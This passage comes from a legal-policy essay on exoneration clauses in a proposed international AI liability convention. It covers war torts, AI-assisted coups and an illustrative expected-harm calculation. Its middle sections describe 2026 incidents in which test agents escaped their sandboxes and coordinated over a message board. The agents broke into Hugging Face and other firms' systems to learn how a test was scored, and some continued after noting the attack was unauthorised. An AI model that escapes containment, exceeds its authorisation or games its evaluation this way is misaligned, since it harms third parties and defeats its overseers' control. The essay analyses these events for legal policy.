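The EU AI Act excludes military AI because, according to its preamble, public international law is the more appropriate framework (Mishcon, *Recital 24*). That law offers very little to a civilian whose house an AI-guided bomb has destroyed. Hathaway and Squires (2026) explain in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* that a state owes compensation for unlawful attacks but not for lawful ones, and that victims often receive nothing even when the attack was unlawful. An attack can kill civilians and still be lawful if the attacker aimed at a military target and did not expect excessive harm.

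The main proposal to close this gap comes from the American law professor Rebecca Crootof. Her paper *War Torts* (2016) starts with autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human direction. A war crime requires someone to have acted intentionally or recklessly. If an autonomous torpedo sinks a cruise ship and kills 3,000 people because of an error nobody foresaw, there may be no war criminal to prosecute. Crootof argued that the state that deployed the weapon should pay for any serious violation of the laws of war, without proof of fault.

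She preferred to hold the state liable rather than an individual, because the state buys the weapons, decides how often to use them and has the money to compensate victims. Her arguments for strict liability are largely the same as those for reactors, but she added that it would encourage states to protect the weapons from hackers. Under her approach, a state would still owe compensation if the enemy had hacked its weapon, whereas an armed-conflict clause would exonerate it. The state could reduce the award if a victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

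Crootof's *War Torts* (2022) later extended the idea to all weapons and to lawful as well as unlawful attacks. This matters for AI because a targeting system's mistake will often be lawful if its users acted reasonably on what they knew. Her *Implementing War Torts* (2023) worked out details such as the type of harm, the standard of causation, the defences and the remedies. She prefers a permanent system to one-off bodies such as the planned claims commission for Ukraine, which help only particular groups of victims.

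For the 2016 version, she suggested a treaty protocol and a special tribunal. Independent officials, similar to prosecutors, would bring cases for victims who could not afford to sue and whose own governments did not want to sue for them. She thought the International Court of Justice was a poor alternative because it can only judge states that consent. At the time, only 72 countries accepted its compulsory jurisdiction, and the United States, China, Russia and France were not among them.

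Powerful states may be reluctant to agree to any of this, but Crootof points out that they often pay already, as long as they do not have to admit guilt. The United States gave $61.8 million to the families of the airliner's passengers in 1996 without accepting fault, and paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. But these voluntary payments do not show that a state would accept a court's right to make it pay. *Tort Liability in Warfare (2024)* argues that nothing in legal doctrine requires states' near-total immunity from such claims and that the policy reasons for it are weak. That may be right, but the states that benefit from the immunity would have to give it up.

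War torts would fit an AI convention of the nuclear type quite neatly, because the developer would pay for harm in peacetime and the state for harm in war. But two courts could disagree about whether an attack was part of an armed conflict. If a state's hackers used a developer's model to poison a town, the developer could argue in one court that the attack was part of an armed conflict, while the state argued before the war-torts tribunal that it was not. If both arguments succeeded, the victims would get nothing from either the developer or the state.

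### Would an AI-assisted seizure of power excuse the developer?

The armed-conflict clause also covers civil war and insurrection. If a group of officers used AI to plan a coup and AI-guided drones to take the capital, their actions would fit the Second Circuit's definition of insurrection, a violent uprising to overthrow the government. Every pattern that has the clause would exempt the developer from liability for people killed in the fighting.

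A president who uses AI to monitor opponents, replace officials who refuse unlawful orders and cancel an election is not rising up against the government, because he already runs it, and he may need little violence. The defence would therefore probably fail, but few victims would have a claim, since conventions do not compensate people for losing their vote. Those whom his police injured or killed might have one, although his own courts may well be the ones to hear it.

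The armed-conflict clause works worst if a developer's own executives use its models to seize power. Read literally, it excuses the company from liability for damage caused by an insurrection, even one led by the company's own management. A third-party-act clause would not excuse the company, because its leaders are not third parties. A court would surely look for a way around the literal reading, perhaps through the old principle that nobody may profit from their own wrong. If it found none, the victims could still sue the executives personally under the nuclear conventions' exception for individuals who intend damage, but they could not sue the company, which has the money to pay them.

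Among current treaties, the Council of Europe's AI convention comes closest to addressing such a seizure. Article 5 requires states to adopt measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers. A president could not easily avoid it by invoking national security, because that exemption assumes respect for democratic institutions. The exclusion for national defence has no such condition, so he might avoid Article 5 more easily by calling his surveillance programme a defence project. Even if Article 5 applies, it places the duty on the state and gives the victims no claim against the developer.

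## What a convention with these clauses would still cover

When AI agents cause serious damage that no person intended, the developer seems to have no culprit or war to point to, unlike in cases of misuse, state attack or military use. The best-documented examples come from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their own test agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

### The break-ins of 2026

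In July 2026 OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It switched off its usual cyber safeguards and ran the test on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past the isolation controls, left messages for one another and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for anything that would help them pass the test.

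OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. Agents joined even when they had acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored, because they expected a check on how they had found their answers. OpenAI had not built that check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

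Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models. The company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. It later found that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently linked to such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. A technical report by OpenAI adds that the agents took over one customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and kept their files in somebody else's storage account.

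Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model broke into the real systems of one of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

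In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model extracted credentials from that company and reached several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers in about an hour. One of them belonged to a security firm, whose credentials the model stole and used to gain further access. In the last, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed anything.

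### What the victims have claimed

None of the organisations that the agents broke into appears to have sued. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he had no plans to, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Instead, he asked OpenAI for the agents' records and $100 million in computing power (The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*). OpenAI later tried to invest $100 million in Hugging Face, but the talks failed, according to Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI por dejar que sus agentes de IA* (2026).

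On 29 September a nonprofit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. LASST's own loss was the staff time it spent explaining the Hugging Face attack to regulators and the public, according to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

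California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, after making only 27 incidents public. It wants an injunction, the return of any gains from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. Neither case appears to have settled.

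Neither suit seeks compensation for Hugging Face's losses. A liability convention might not have provided any either, because copied data is not among the kinds of harm that conventions mainly cover. Hugging Face's best claim would be for the cost of containing the intrusion, if the convention covered preventive measures, as nuclear law does.

The convention's scope could also be a problem. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a treaty that covered only products on the market would not cover it. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, avoids this by treating development and training, as well as release, as hazardous activities.

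The clauses are easier to test against a case with worse harm. Suppose a developer's test agents get into a hospital network while looking for answers, the network fails, and patients die. Their families sue the developer under a convention that covers testing.

### Could a developer blame its own agent?

Under the nuclear pattern the developer has no defence, because nobody was at war. Under the oil or precaution pattern, it might argue that the agent was a third party that caused the damage on purpose. LASST evidently expects this kind of argument. In a blog post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, it argues that developers cannot escape the consequences of unsafe actions by claiming that "an AI did it".

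The argument has some basis. OpenAI itself described the incident as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". One agent wrote in its recorded reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then carried on. If a human contractor had written that and carried on, a court could easily find that he broke in deliberately. The oil convention also does not define "third party".

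The most basic objection to treating an AI agent as the third party is that a party in law is a person. The oil convention defines "person" as an individual, a partnership, or a public or private body, including a state, and software is none of these. The defence also assumes that someone else is answerable for the damage, and the convention preserves the shipowner's right of recourse against them. An agent has no money and cannot be sued, so if the court excused the developer, the families would have no one to pursue. Ritti (2026) points out in *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct* that American law already refuses to recognise AI as an author or inventor. It would be odd to refuse an agent every other legal capacity and then treat it as the culprit in order to excuse its developer.

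Even if the agent did count as a person, it would probably be grouped with the developer, as a tanker's crew is with the shipowner, because it runs on the developer's computers and carries out the developer's task. Employers are generally liable for an employee who does his job in a forbidden way, but not for one who pursues his own business. By OpenAI's account, its agents were doing their job in a forbidden way, since they were trying to pass the test.

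A developer would have a better argument if an agent had abandoned its task. Some of the agents in July came close, because they stopped working on their own problems and began collecting access and credentials for the group. But the agent is the hazard for which the convention makes the developer liable, as oil is for a shipowner, so the agent's departure from its task would not excuse the developer.

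Intent is a further obstacle, and developers' own public statements have made it harder to overcome. OpenAI told the public that its models acted without malicious intent (Fortune, 2026), and a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic says that its models mostly took the real systems for part of a simulation. These statements would defeat a defence that requires intent to cause damage. The Basel Protocol's looser test of intent would suit the developer better, because the agents plainly meant to break in.

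Criminal law has the opposite problem. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, notes that the UK's hacking statute dates from 1990 and may not fit a case where the human fault was negligence or recklessness in designing, containing or deploying the system. A strict-liability convention avoids this gap because the families would not have to show that anyone had a guilty mind.

#### Warnings and switched-off safeguards

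Even if a court accepted all of that and treated the agent as a third party with intent, the developer would still have to show that the agent "wholly" caused the harm, or that it succeeded despite appropriate safety measures. It could show neither on the July facts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's own report as an account of missed signals. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected server and resumed testing on 7 July, the day before the activity that led to the break-in began.

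The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* goes further and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". That is an allegation, but the dates come from OpenAI. Anthropic would also have trouble, because it acknowledged that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the intrusions.

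A developer could fairly defend switching off the safeguards, since it cannot measure what a model can do if a filter blocks the attempt. A court that accepted this defence would probably expect stronger containment in exchange, and containment failed in both companies' tests.

#### Legal personality

Legislators could give AI systems legal personality, as they have done for companies. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would then be responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission did not take up the idea. An agent that had to hold insurance could pay victims directly, so they would not have to work out which company was behind it. The main objection is that a developer could give each agent a small balance and keep the profits.

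Granting AI systems legal personality would do more harm under a convention with a third-party-act clause, because the system itself would count as the third party. One country's statute could then weaken the claims of victims in every other member state. The drafters could prevent this by providing that no AI system counts as a third party, much as the model bill bars any defence based on a model's autonomy.

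#### An uprising of agents

A developer might also plead the armed-conflict clause if its AI agents seized control of infrastructure or weapons on a large scale, arguing that this was an insurrection. A court should reject the defence, because the drafters excused operators for upheavals that a company neither starts nor can guard against, and here the force would have come from inside the company.

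It is less clear whether the convention would cover damage done by the government's response. If the air force bombed a data centre to stop the agents and killed people nearby, the developer would argue that the bombing caused the deaths. The victims would reply that the bombing was a reasonable measure against a danger the developer had created. Nuclear law would hold the operator liable for the cost of such a measure, and for any damage it caused, if the measure was reasonable.

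### When an agent goes further than a criminal intended

A malicious instruction can cause harm far beyond its target. A criminal's agent might take down a country's payment network while robbing one bank, so that shops close, a hospital cannot buy supplies, and people die. Anthropic's software package shows how this could happen. The model had a single fictional target, but its code ran on strangers' computers, and it had no information about the security firm until that firm's scanner installed the package. A thief who gave an agent the same kind of assignment could easily cause losses he neither wanted nor foresaw.

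Under the nuclear pattern, the developer is liable for all the losses, because the theft was not an act of war. Under the patterns with a third-party-act clause, it matters that the thief intended only some of the losses. The oil convention's defence concerns particular damage, so a court could assess each loss separately. The thief intended the bank's loss, so the developer has the same uncertain defence there as in any case of private misuse. The thief did not intend the deaths, though the developer would answer that an intention to cause some damage is enough. It would then have to show that the thief "wholly" caused the deaths, even though the agent chose the method that led to them. That argument should fail, for the same reason that the developer cannot blame the agent when no criminal is involved.

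Under the precaution pattern, the safety measures that count may depend on the harm. A developer may have good filters against requests to rob banks, which the thief got past, but nothing that keeps an agent within the limits of what its user asked for. Filters would be the appropriate measure against the theft, while preventing the deaths would take some limit on what the agent can do. The developer would probably escape liability for the bank's loss but not for the deaths.

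Under the terrorism-excluding pattern, the result depends on how a court describes the event. If extremists tell an agent to deface a ministry's website and the agent disables the emergency telephone lines, the developer will call the whole event terrorism. The families of people who could not reach an ambulance will say that only the defacement was terrorism. There is too little case law on express exonerations for terrorism to show which description a court would prefer.

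The armed-conflict clause could excuse more of the damage an agent does beyond its orders. Suppose that in wartime an army tells an agent to disable one radar station, and the agent also stops the water pumps of a neutral neighbour. The developer would compare this to a stray missile, whose strike remains an act of war wherever it lands. The victims would argue that the agent's choice of a new target came between the order and the damage, so the damage was not "directly due" to the fighting. They have a reasonable chance under the nuclear wording, but would probably lose under the oil convention's "resulted from" wording.

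An outsider's instruction may also reach an agent indirectly, through other agents. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. One agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another wrote "GO" on their message board and set a six-minute deadline. A saboteur who could write on such a board might direct hundreds of agents with a single message. The saboteur would be a third party acting with intent, but the developer would still have to explain why its agents followed an outsider's instructions.

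### The four routes together

The table shows the likely outcomes for victims on each route, assuming that they can prove the model caused the harm and that the convention does not exclude military systems.

| Route | Nuclear pattern | Oil pattern | Precaution pattern | Terrorism-excluding pattern | No-exoneration pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private misuse | Covered | Probably covered, but uncertain if safeguards were sound | Covered only if safeguards were poor | Covered unless the attack was terrorism | Covered |
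| State attack | Covered in peacetime, not in war | Probably covered in peacetime, not in war | Depends on safeguards in peacetime, not covered in war | Probably covered in peacetime, not in war | Covered |
| Military use | Not covered, except perhaps a war begun by mistake | Not covered | Not covered, except perhaps a war begun by mistake | Not covered, except perhaps a war begun by mistake | Covered |
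| Unintended agent harm | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The share of total risk that each pattern covers depends on the expected harm from each route, which is each possible loss weighted by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths therefore counts as much as a thousand certain deaths. To calculate the share covered, each route's share of expected harm is multiplied by the chance that the developer's defences fail, and the results for the four routes are added together.

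The inputs below are invented to show how the calculation works. The shares are 0.35 for private misuse, 0.25 for state attacks, 0.10 for military use and 0.30 for unintended agent harm. The armed-conflict clause has a 0.6 chance of excusing the developer after a state attack and always excuses it after military use. The sole-cause clause has a 0.5 chance of succeeding, and the precaution clause has a 0.3 chance. The terrorism clause has a 0.8 chance of succeeding in cases of private misuse and never succeeds in cases of state attack. No clause excuses the developer for unintended agent harm.

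Under the oil pattern, the developer has two defences after a state attack, and victims recover only if both fail. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so state attacks add 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 to the total.

| Route | Share of expected harm | Nuclear | Oil | Precaution | Terrorism-excluding | No exoneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private misuse | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.245 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
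| State attack | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Military use | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Unintended agent harm | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total covered | 1 | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.615 | 0.47 | 1 |

With these numbers, the armed-conflict clause removes a quarter of expected harm from the convention's coverage. Adding an exoneration for terrorism removes a further 0.28 of the total. Agent harm makes up more than half of what the oil and terrorism-excluding patterns still cover. If states exclude military systems altogether, coverage falls to 0.90 of expected harm even under the no-exoneration pattern.

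#### What changes the result

The 0.6 is perhaps the hardest input to defend. It should be lower if most state attacks are covert and happen in peacetime, because the developer must then prove both who carried out the attack and that it was part of a war. It should be higher if a major war would cause most of the harm, which is plausible when the measure is expected harm rather than the number of attacks. The next table varies the 0.6 and then the shares, listed in the order private misuse, state attack, military use and agent harm.

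| Inputs | Nuclear | Oil | Precaution | Terrorism-excluding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.615 | 0.47 |
| Armed-conflict clause succeeds after 0.2 of state attacks | 0.85 | 0.575 | 0.685 | 0.57 |
| Armed-conflict clause succeeds after 0.9 of state attacks | 0.675 | 0.488 | 0.563 | 0.395 |
| Mostly private misuse (0.60, 0.20, 0.05, 0.15) | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.626 | 0.35 |
| Mostly states and armies (0.15, 0.45, 0.25, 0.15) | 0.48 | 0.315 | 0.381 | 0.36 |
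| Mostly agents (0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.70) | 0.89 | 0.795 | 0.833 | 0.77 |

The nuclear pattern covers more harm than the other three in every row, because they all contain its clause and add another. The order of those three varies. The terrorism-excluding pattern covers more than the oil pattern when states and armies cause most of the harm, since a terrorism clause does not remove liability for a peacetime attack by a state.

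The comparison between the oil and precaution patterns depends heavily on the assumption that the sole-cause clause succeeds more often than the precaution clause. In the analysis of private misuse, however, the precaution clause seems more likely to succeed for a developer with well-tested safeguards. Swapping the two chances of success would also swap the two totals.

Multiplying the chances also assumes that the two defences succeed or fail independently, which may not be true. Depending on how far they overlap, the oil pattern covers between 0.475 and 0.575, and the precaution pattern between 0.57 and 0.645.

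Whether an agent can be a third party matters more. If courts treated agents like human attackers, the third-party-act clause would also apply to the fourth route, and coverage would fall to 0.375 under the oil pattern and 0.525 under the precaution pattern. In the mixed case, where agents overshoot their instructions, coverage would rise. If this moved a tenth of all expected harm from private misuse to agent harm, coverage would be 0.575 under the oil pattern and 0.55 under the terrorism-excluding pattern.

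Published estimates do not divide risk in quite this way. *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Those figures would support a mix weighted towards agents, but the pandemic figure is not limited to pandemics involving AI, and Ord did not separate states from private groups. After a catastrophe on that scale, few people would be left to claim compensation, and there might be no court to hear their claims.

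These totals measure the harm someone would be liable for, which can be far more than victims receive. If a convention capped liability at €700 million and one attack caused €100 billion of damage, a fully covered victim would get less than one cent from the developer for each euro of damage.

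## Options for an AI convention's exoneration clause

States negotiating an AI convention could copy one of the five patterns, attach conditions to the defences, or replace the defences with a cap or a fund. Which option makes sense depends on whether the reasons for excusing reactor and tanker operators also hold for AI developers. The sample clauses below do not come from any treaty or negotiation.

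### Reasons to excuse the developer

The most practical argument for exoneration is that if no insurer will cover an enemy's attack, a developer cannot meet a duty to insure against it and can pay only what it owns. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) states that the market cannot currently insure extreme AI catastrophes, because insurers have no past losses on which to base a price and one event could cost more than any single insurer holds. In Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor who has written proposals on liability for AI catastrophes, estimates that liability policies top out at around $10 billion. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure American regulators use, that would cover compensation for 1,000 deaths.

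These are reasons to limit what a developer owes, whatever caused the harm. An accident that kills a million people is as uninsurable as an attack that does, while an attack that kills ten is fairly easy to insure. But war poses a separate problem for insurers because it can hit thousands of their customers at once. Drafters could exclude war from the compulsory insurance and have the state guarantee payment, much as Germany does for its reactors.

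A developer has no control over an enemy that fires a missile at a data centre, but it has much more control over someone who uses its model, because it writes the safeguards and can close accounts. Industry groups dispute this. Gilrein (2026), writing for the trade group TechNet about a liability bill in Rhode Island, objected that developers would be liable for downstream uses they do not control, especially if they publish their models openly. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) added that the original developer can barely see how others use its model. Both objections are strongest for models with published weights, but the developer of such a model gave up control by choosing to publish it.

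In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil contrasts AI with guns. A gun that works for defending a home also works for murder, whereas developers already train models to answer some requests and refuse others. This slightly overstates how well the safeguards work, since determined testers keep getting past them. Still, developers can reduce misuse even though they cannot eliminate it, which is the usual position of anyone who faces strict liability.

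#### Blame and the user's intent

The attacker is the wrongdoer, so it seems fair for the attacker to pay. In 2005 the US Congress acted on that view when it protected gun makers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. Weil worked with legislators on bills in New York and Rhode Island that take a similar approach to AI.

The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a bill covering only very large models, would make a developer strictly liable to people other than the user when its model does something that would be negligent, tortious or criminal if an adult human did it. The rule would apply only if neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. According to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards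 for AI* (2025), the sponsors of Rhode Island's version wanted to cover only accidental harm because a user who means harm is already liable as if they had acted without AI.

A claim against the attackers would not help a man whose wife died in an engineered outbreak, since they are probably dead, in prison or penniless. A convention can instead make the developer compensate him and give the developer a right of recourse against the attackers. The New York bill would leave him worse off than the oil pollution conventions would. Under those conventions, a shipowner has to prove that a saboteur meant harm to escape liability. Under the bill, the absence of intent is a condition for strict liability, which the victim would normally have to prove. If he could not, he would be left with an ordinary negligence claim.

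The wording also works badly for the break-ins of July 2026. A developer that runs its own model in a test is arguably also the model's user. If the developer could have anticipated the break-in, the condition is not met and strict liability does not apply, so victims have a weaker claim when the accident was more foreseeable. A court would probably read "user" to mean someone other than the developer, but the bill does not specify this.

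People sometimes blame others as well as the attacker. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* reports that Florida prosecutors were investigating whether ChatGPT had helped a student accused of killing two people on a university campus. The state's attorney general said a person who had given the same answers would face a murder charge.

#### Whether states would ratify

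The hardest argument to answer concerns ratification. The United States and China may never ratify a convention that makes their companies pay for other countries' wars, and victims gain nothing from a treaty that is not in force.

American state politics offers some evidence, though only about domestic law. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier models. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, only each state's attorney general can enforce them, and victims get no right to sue. Legislators have evidently found it easier to demand safety plans than compensation. Voters may be less reluctant to hold companies liable. Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026) relays a claim by the policy director of the Secure AI project that 90 per cent of people polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability.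 His group campaigns for stricter rules, and a question about "exempting" companies invites that answer, so the figure probably overstates support for liability. It also does not measure opinion on liability for harm caused by war.

Weil raises the related worry that developers might move to countries with weak liability rules. They would still be liable wherever they hurt people, but a judgment is hard to enforce against a company with no assets there. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. A liability convention would normally include such a rule, so even a country that dislikes strict liability might gain by joining, because its victims could collect abroad.

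### Reasons to keep the developer liable

Developers know more about their models than any regulator does. Weil's main argument for strict liability is that it leaves them to decide which precautions are worth taking, including waiting six months before a release. A developer that would not be liable for an attack has less reason to prevent one. This argument depends on the developer being able to reduce the risk, so it supports liability for misuse and stolen weights far better than liability for a bombed data centre.

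The defences would also exclude much of the harm people want the treaty to cover. On the invented figures used earlier, the armed-conflict clause alone excludes a quarter of expected harm, and a terrorism exoneration excludes about another quarter. A developer could answer that accidents by AI agents would remain covered under every pattern and may turn out to be the larger danger. But campaigners also cite deliberate misuse. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) uses help with a bioweapon as its example of how frontier AI could cause mass casualties.

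The remaining objection to the defences is that victims of an excused attack go unpaid. This objection is weaker than it looks, because abolishing the defences would not give developers more money to pay victims. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than any AI company could pay. For a very large attack, compensation depends more on who else will pay than on whether the developer has a defence.

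A defence harms victims most when the convention also bars other lawsuits. Drafters could let victims sue under national law whenever the operator is excused. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the ARCH Act, preserves all other claims against the developer. By contrast, the Rhode Island General Assembly's current bill, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), gives the developer an "absolute defense", even to claims under existing law, if the AI system met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. An injured person could therefore be worse off with the bill than without it.

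### No exoneration

A clause without defences could read:

> The operator shall compensate for all damage that its AI system causes. It is no defence that armed conflict, terrorism or the intentional act of any person contributed to the damage, or that the system acted autonomously. No such event or act breaks the chain of causation.

The ARCH Act comes closest to this. It applies to "catastrophic harm", defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It has no defence for war or misuse, no cap on liability and no duty to insure.

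The last sentence of the sample clause is meant to close a gap in the Act. The Act uses proximate cause, the legal test of whether a cause is close enough to the harm to count, to decide which developers belong to the responsible chain and how they share the cost. The Future of Life Institute's text excludes autonomy as a defence but does not mention criminals or armies, so a developer could argue that an attacker's crime was the only proximate cause. That argument might fail. In 1978 Alaska's Supreme Court held a company liable after thieves deliberately blew up its explosives store and damaged buildings up to two miles away, because theft and arson are among the risks of storing explosives. Another state's court might decide differently, and a treaty that dozens of national courts will apply should settle the point.

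The Act is less strict about open weights. A developer that publishes a model's weights is liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm that occurs within five years of release. Help with a known type of weapon is plainly foreseeable, since developers test for it. The time limit is harder to defend, because a published model never disappears and better tools can make an old model more useful to an attacker. The Act sets no such limit when thieves steal a model that the developer kept private. On a literal reading, a company that expected its weights to be stolen could limit its liability to five years by publishing them first.

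*Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should…*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the Legal Priorities Project, a research group, made a similar recommendation to the US Senate. The group recommended strict liability for attacks on infrastructure, attacks with high-risk weapons, and malicious use of stolen systems or open weights.

The main problem with allowing no defences is that developers would be liable for acts of war. If an army used a stolen model to kill 100,000 people, the victims' claims would bankrupt the developer, and people its products had injured in peacetime would have to share what was left with them. A government could also exploit the rule by stealing a rival country's leading model and using it covertly against a third country, leaving the developer to face the lawsuits. The nuclear pattern has this weakness too, but only for attacks short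 of war.

### A defence for war alone

The armed-conflict clause would need some repairs before drafters copied it into an AI treaty:

> The operator is not liable if it proves that both the incident and the damage were directly due to an act of armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection. This defence does not apply if the operator, its managers or its AI system started the conflict, or if the operator supplied the system to the armed forces that caused the damage. If the defence succeeds, victims keep their claims under national law.

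If the clause requires an act of war to be directly linked to both the incident and the damage, it does not cover a false alarm that leads to a war, since the false alarm was not itself an act of war. The exception for managers stops a company from using an insurrection led by its own executives as a defence.

The exception for suppliers to armed forces is more controversial. The nuclear conventions excused operators because a power company has no part in its country's wars, whereas a developer that sells targeting software takes part in them and is paid for it. The developer could ask its customer to bear the risk, and the American government can already agree to indemnify defence contractors against unusually hazardous risks. States that want cheap military software would resist this, and those most likely to need the exception would probably insist on excluding military systems from the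 treaty.

The repaired clause still leaves victims of wartime attacks with no one to compensate them, and courts must still distinguish a covert state attack from an act of war. But it does make developers pay for private misuse, where their safeguards matter most.

### A defence for developers with good safeguards

Drafters could add a second defence for harm that outsiders cause deliberately, available only to developers with good security. Its effect would depend largely on who decides what counts as good security.

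#### Letting the developer decide

Illinois considered a very weak version in 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), better known as SB 3444, would exempt a developer from liability for "critical harms" it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol before releasing the model. The protocol would need only a high-level summary of the company's tests, thresholds and precautions, and nobody would have to approve it.

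A developer that had written such a protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements for AI models or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The models did not have to pass the agency's tests.

This shield would have been broader than any of the treaty patterns. It would have covered deaths from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons made with the model's help, and crimes the model committed without meaningful human involvement, so a developer could have avoided liability for its own agents' crimes. It would also have blocked negligence claims as well as strict liability. Oddly, it would not have covered harm from a human hacker using the model to shut down a power grid, unless the attack also involved one of those weapons, because the definition of "critical harm" did not include that case.

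OpenAI supported the bill in April, while Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for developers. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes the law professor Anat Lior, who pointed out that fault typically does not matter for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove. A later post by Miller (2026) relays OpenAI's written testimony from May, in which the company disavowed the liability shield and said it had backed the bill for its other provisions.

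The bill never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the committee's deadline three times, then sent the bill back to its assignments committee on 22 May. BillTrack50 (2026) lists no later action. The governor signed a different AI safety law on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

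#### Auditors, governments and courts

That law began as SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed. From 2028 it requires large developers to have independent audits. The audits check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient.

A government could set the standard, but then the developer's home state would in effect decide whether foreign victims get paid. The United States would certify the safeguards of American companies, and China those of Chinese ones. Judges are more independent, but they would decide after the attack, when any weakness looks obvious, and their decisions would differ between countries.

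A workable clause might use assessors whom the member states appoint together:

> The operator is not liable for damage that a third party caused intentionally if the operator proves that (a) before the damage, assessors appointed by the States Parties had tested its safeguards and its protection of model weights against that kind of attacker and approved them; (b) it kept the approved measures in force; and (c) it had no unanswered warning of the weakness the attacker used. An AI system is not a third party.

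The phrase "of that kind" means that a developer whose security could stop criminals but not spies would lose the defence after a theft by spies. Today's leading developers would lose it, judging by their own published assessments. Approval before the event would also spare the widower a long trial over what a careful company would have done. But the arrangement would need a standing body with enough experts to test every major model, and no such international body exists.

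#### Does the defence bring fault back?

This works largely like a negligence rule, since the widower loses if the developer was careful. Unlike in a negligence case, though, the developer must prove that it was careful, and must have proved most of this in advance.

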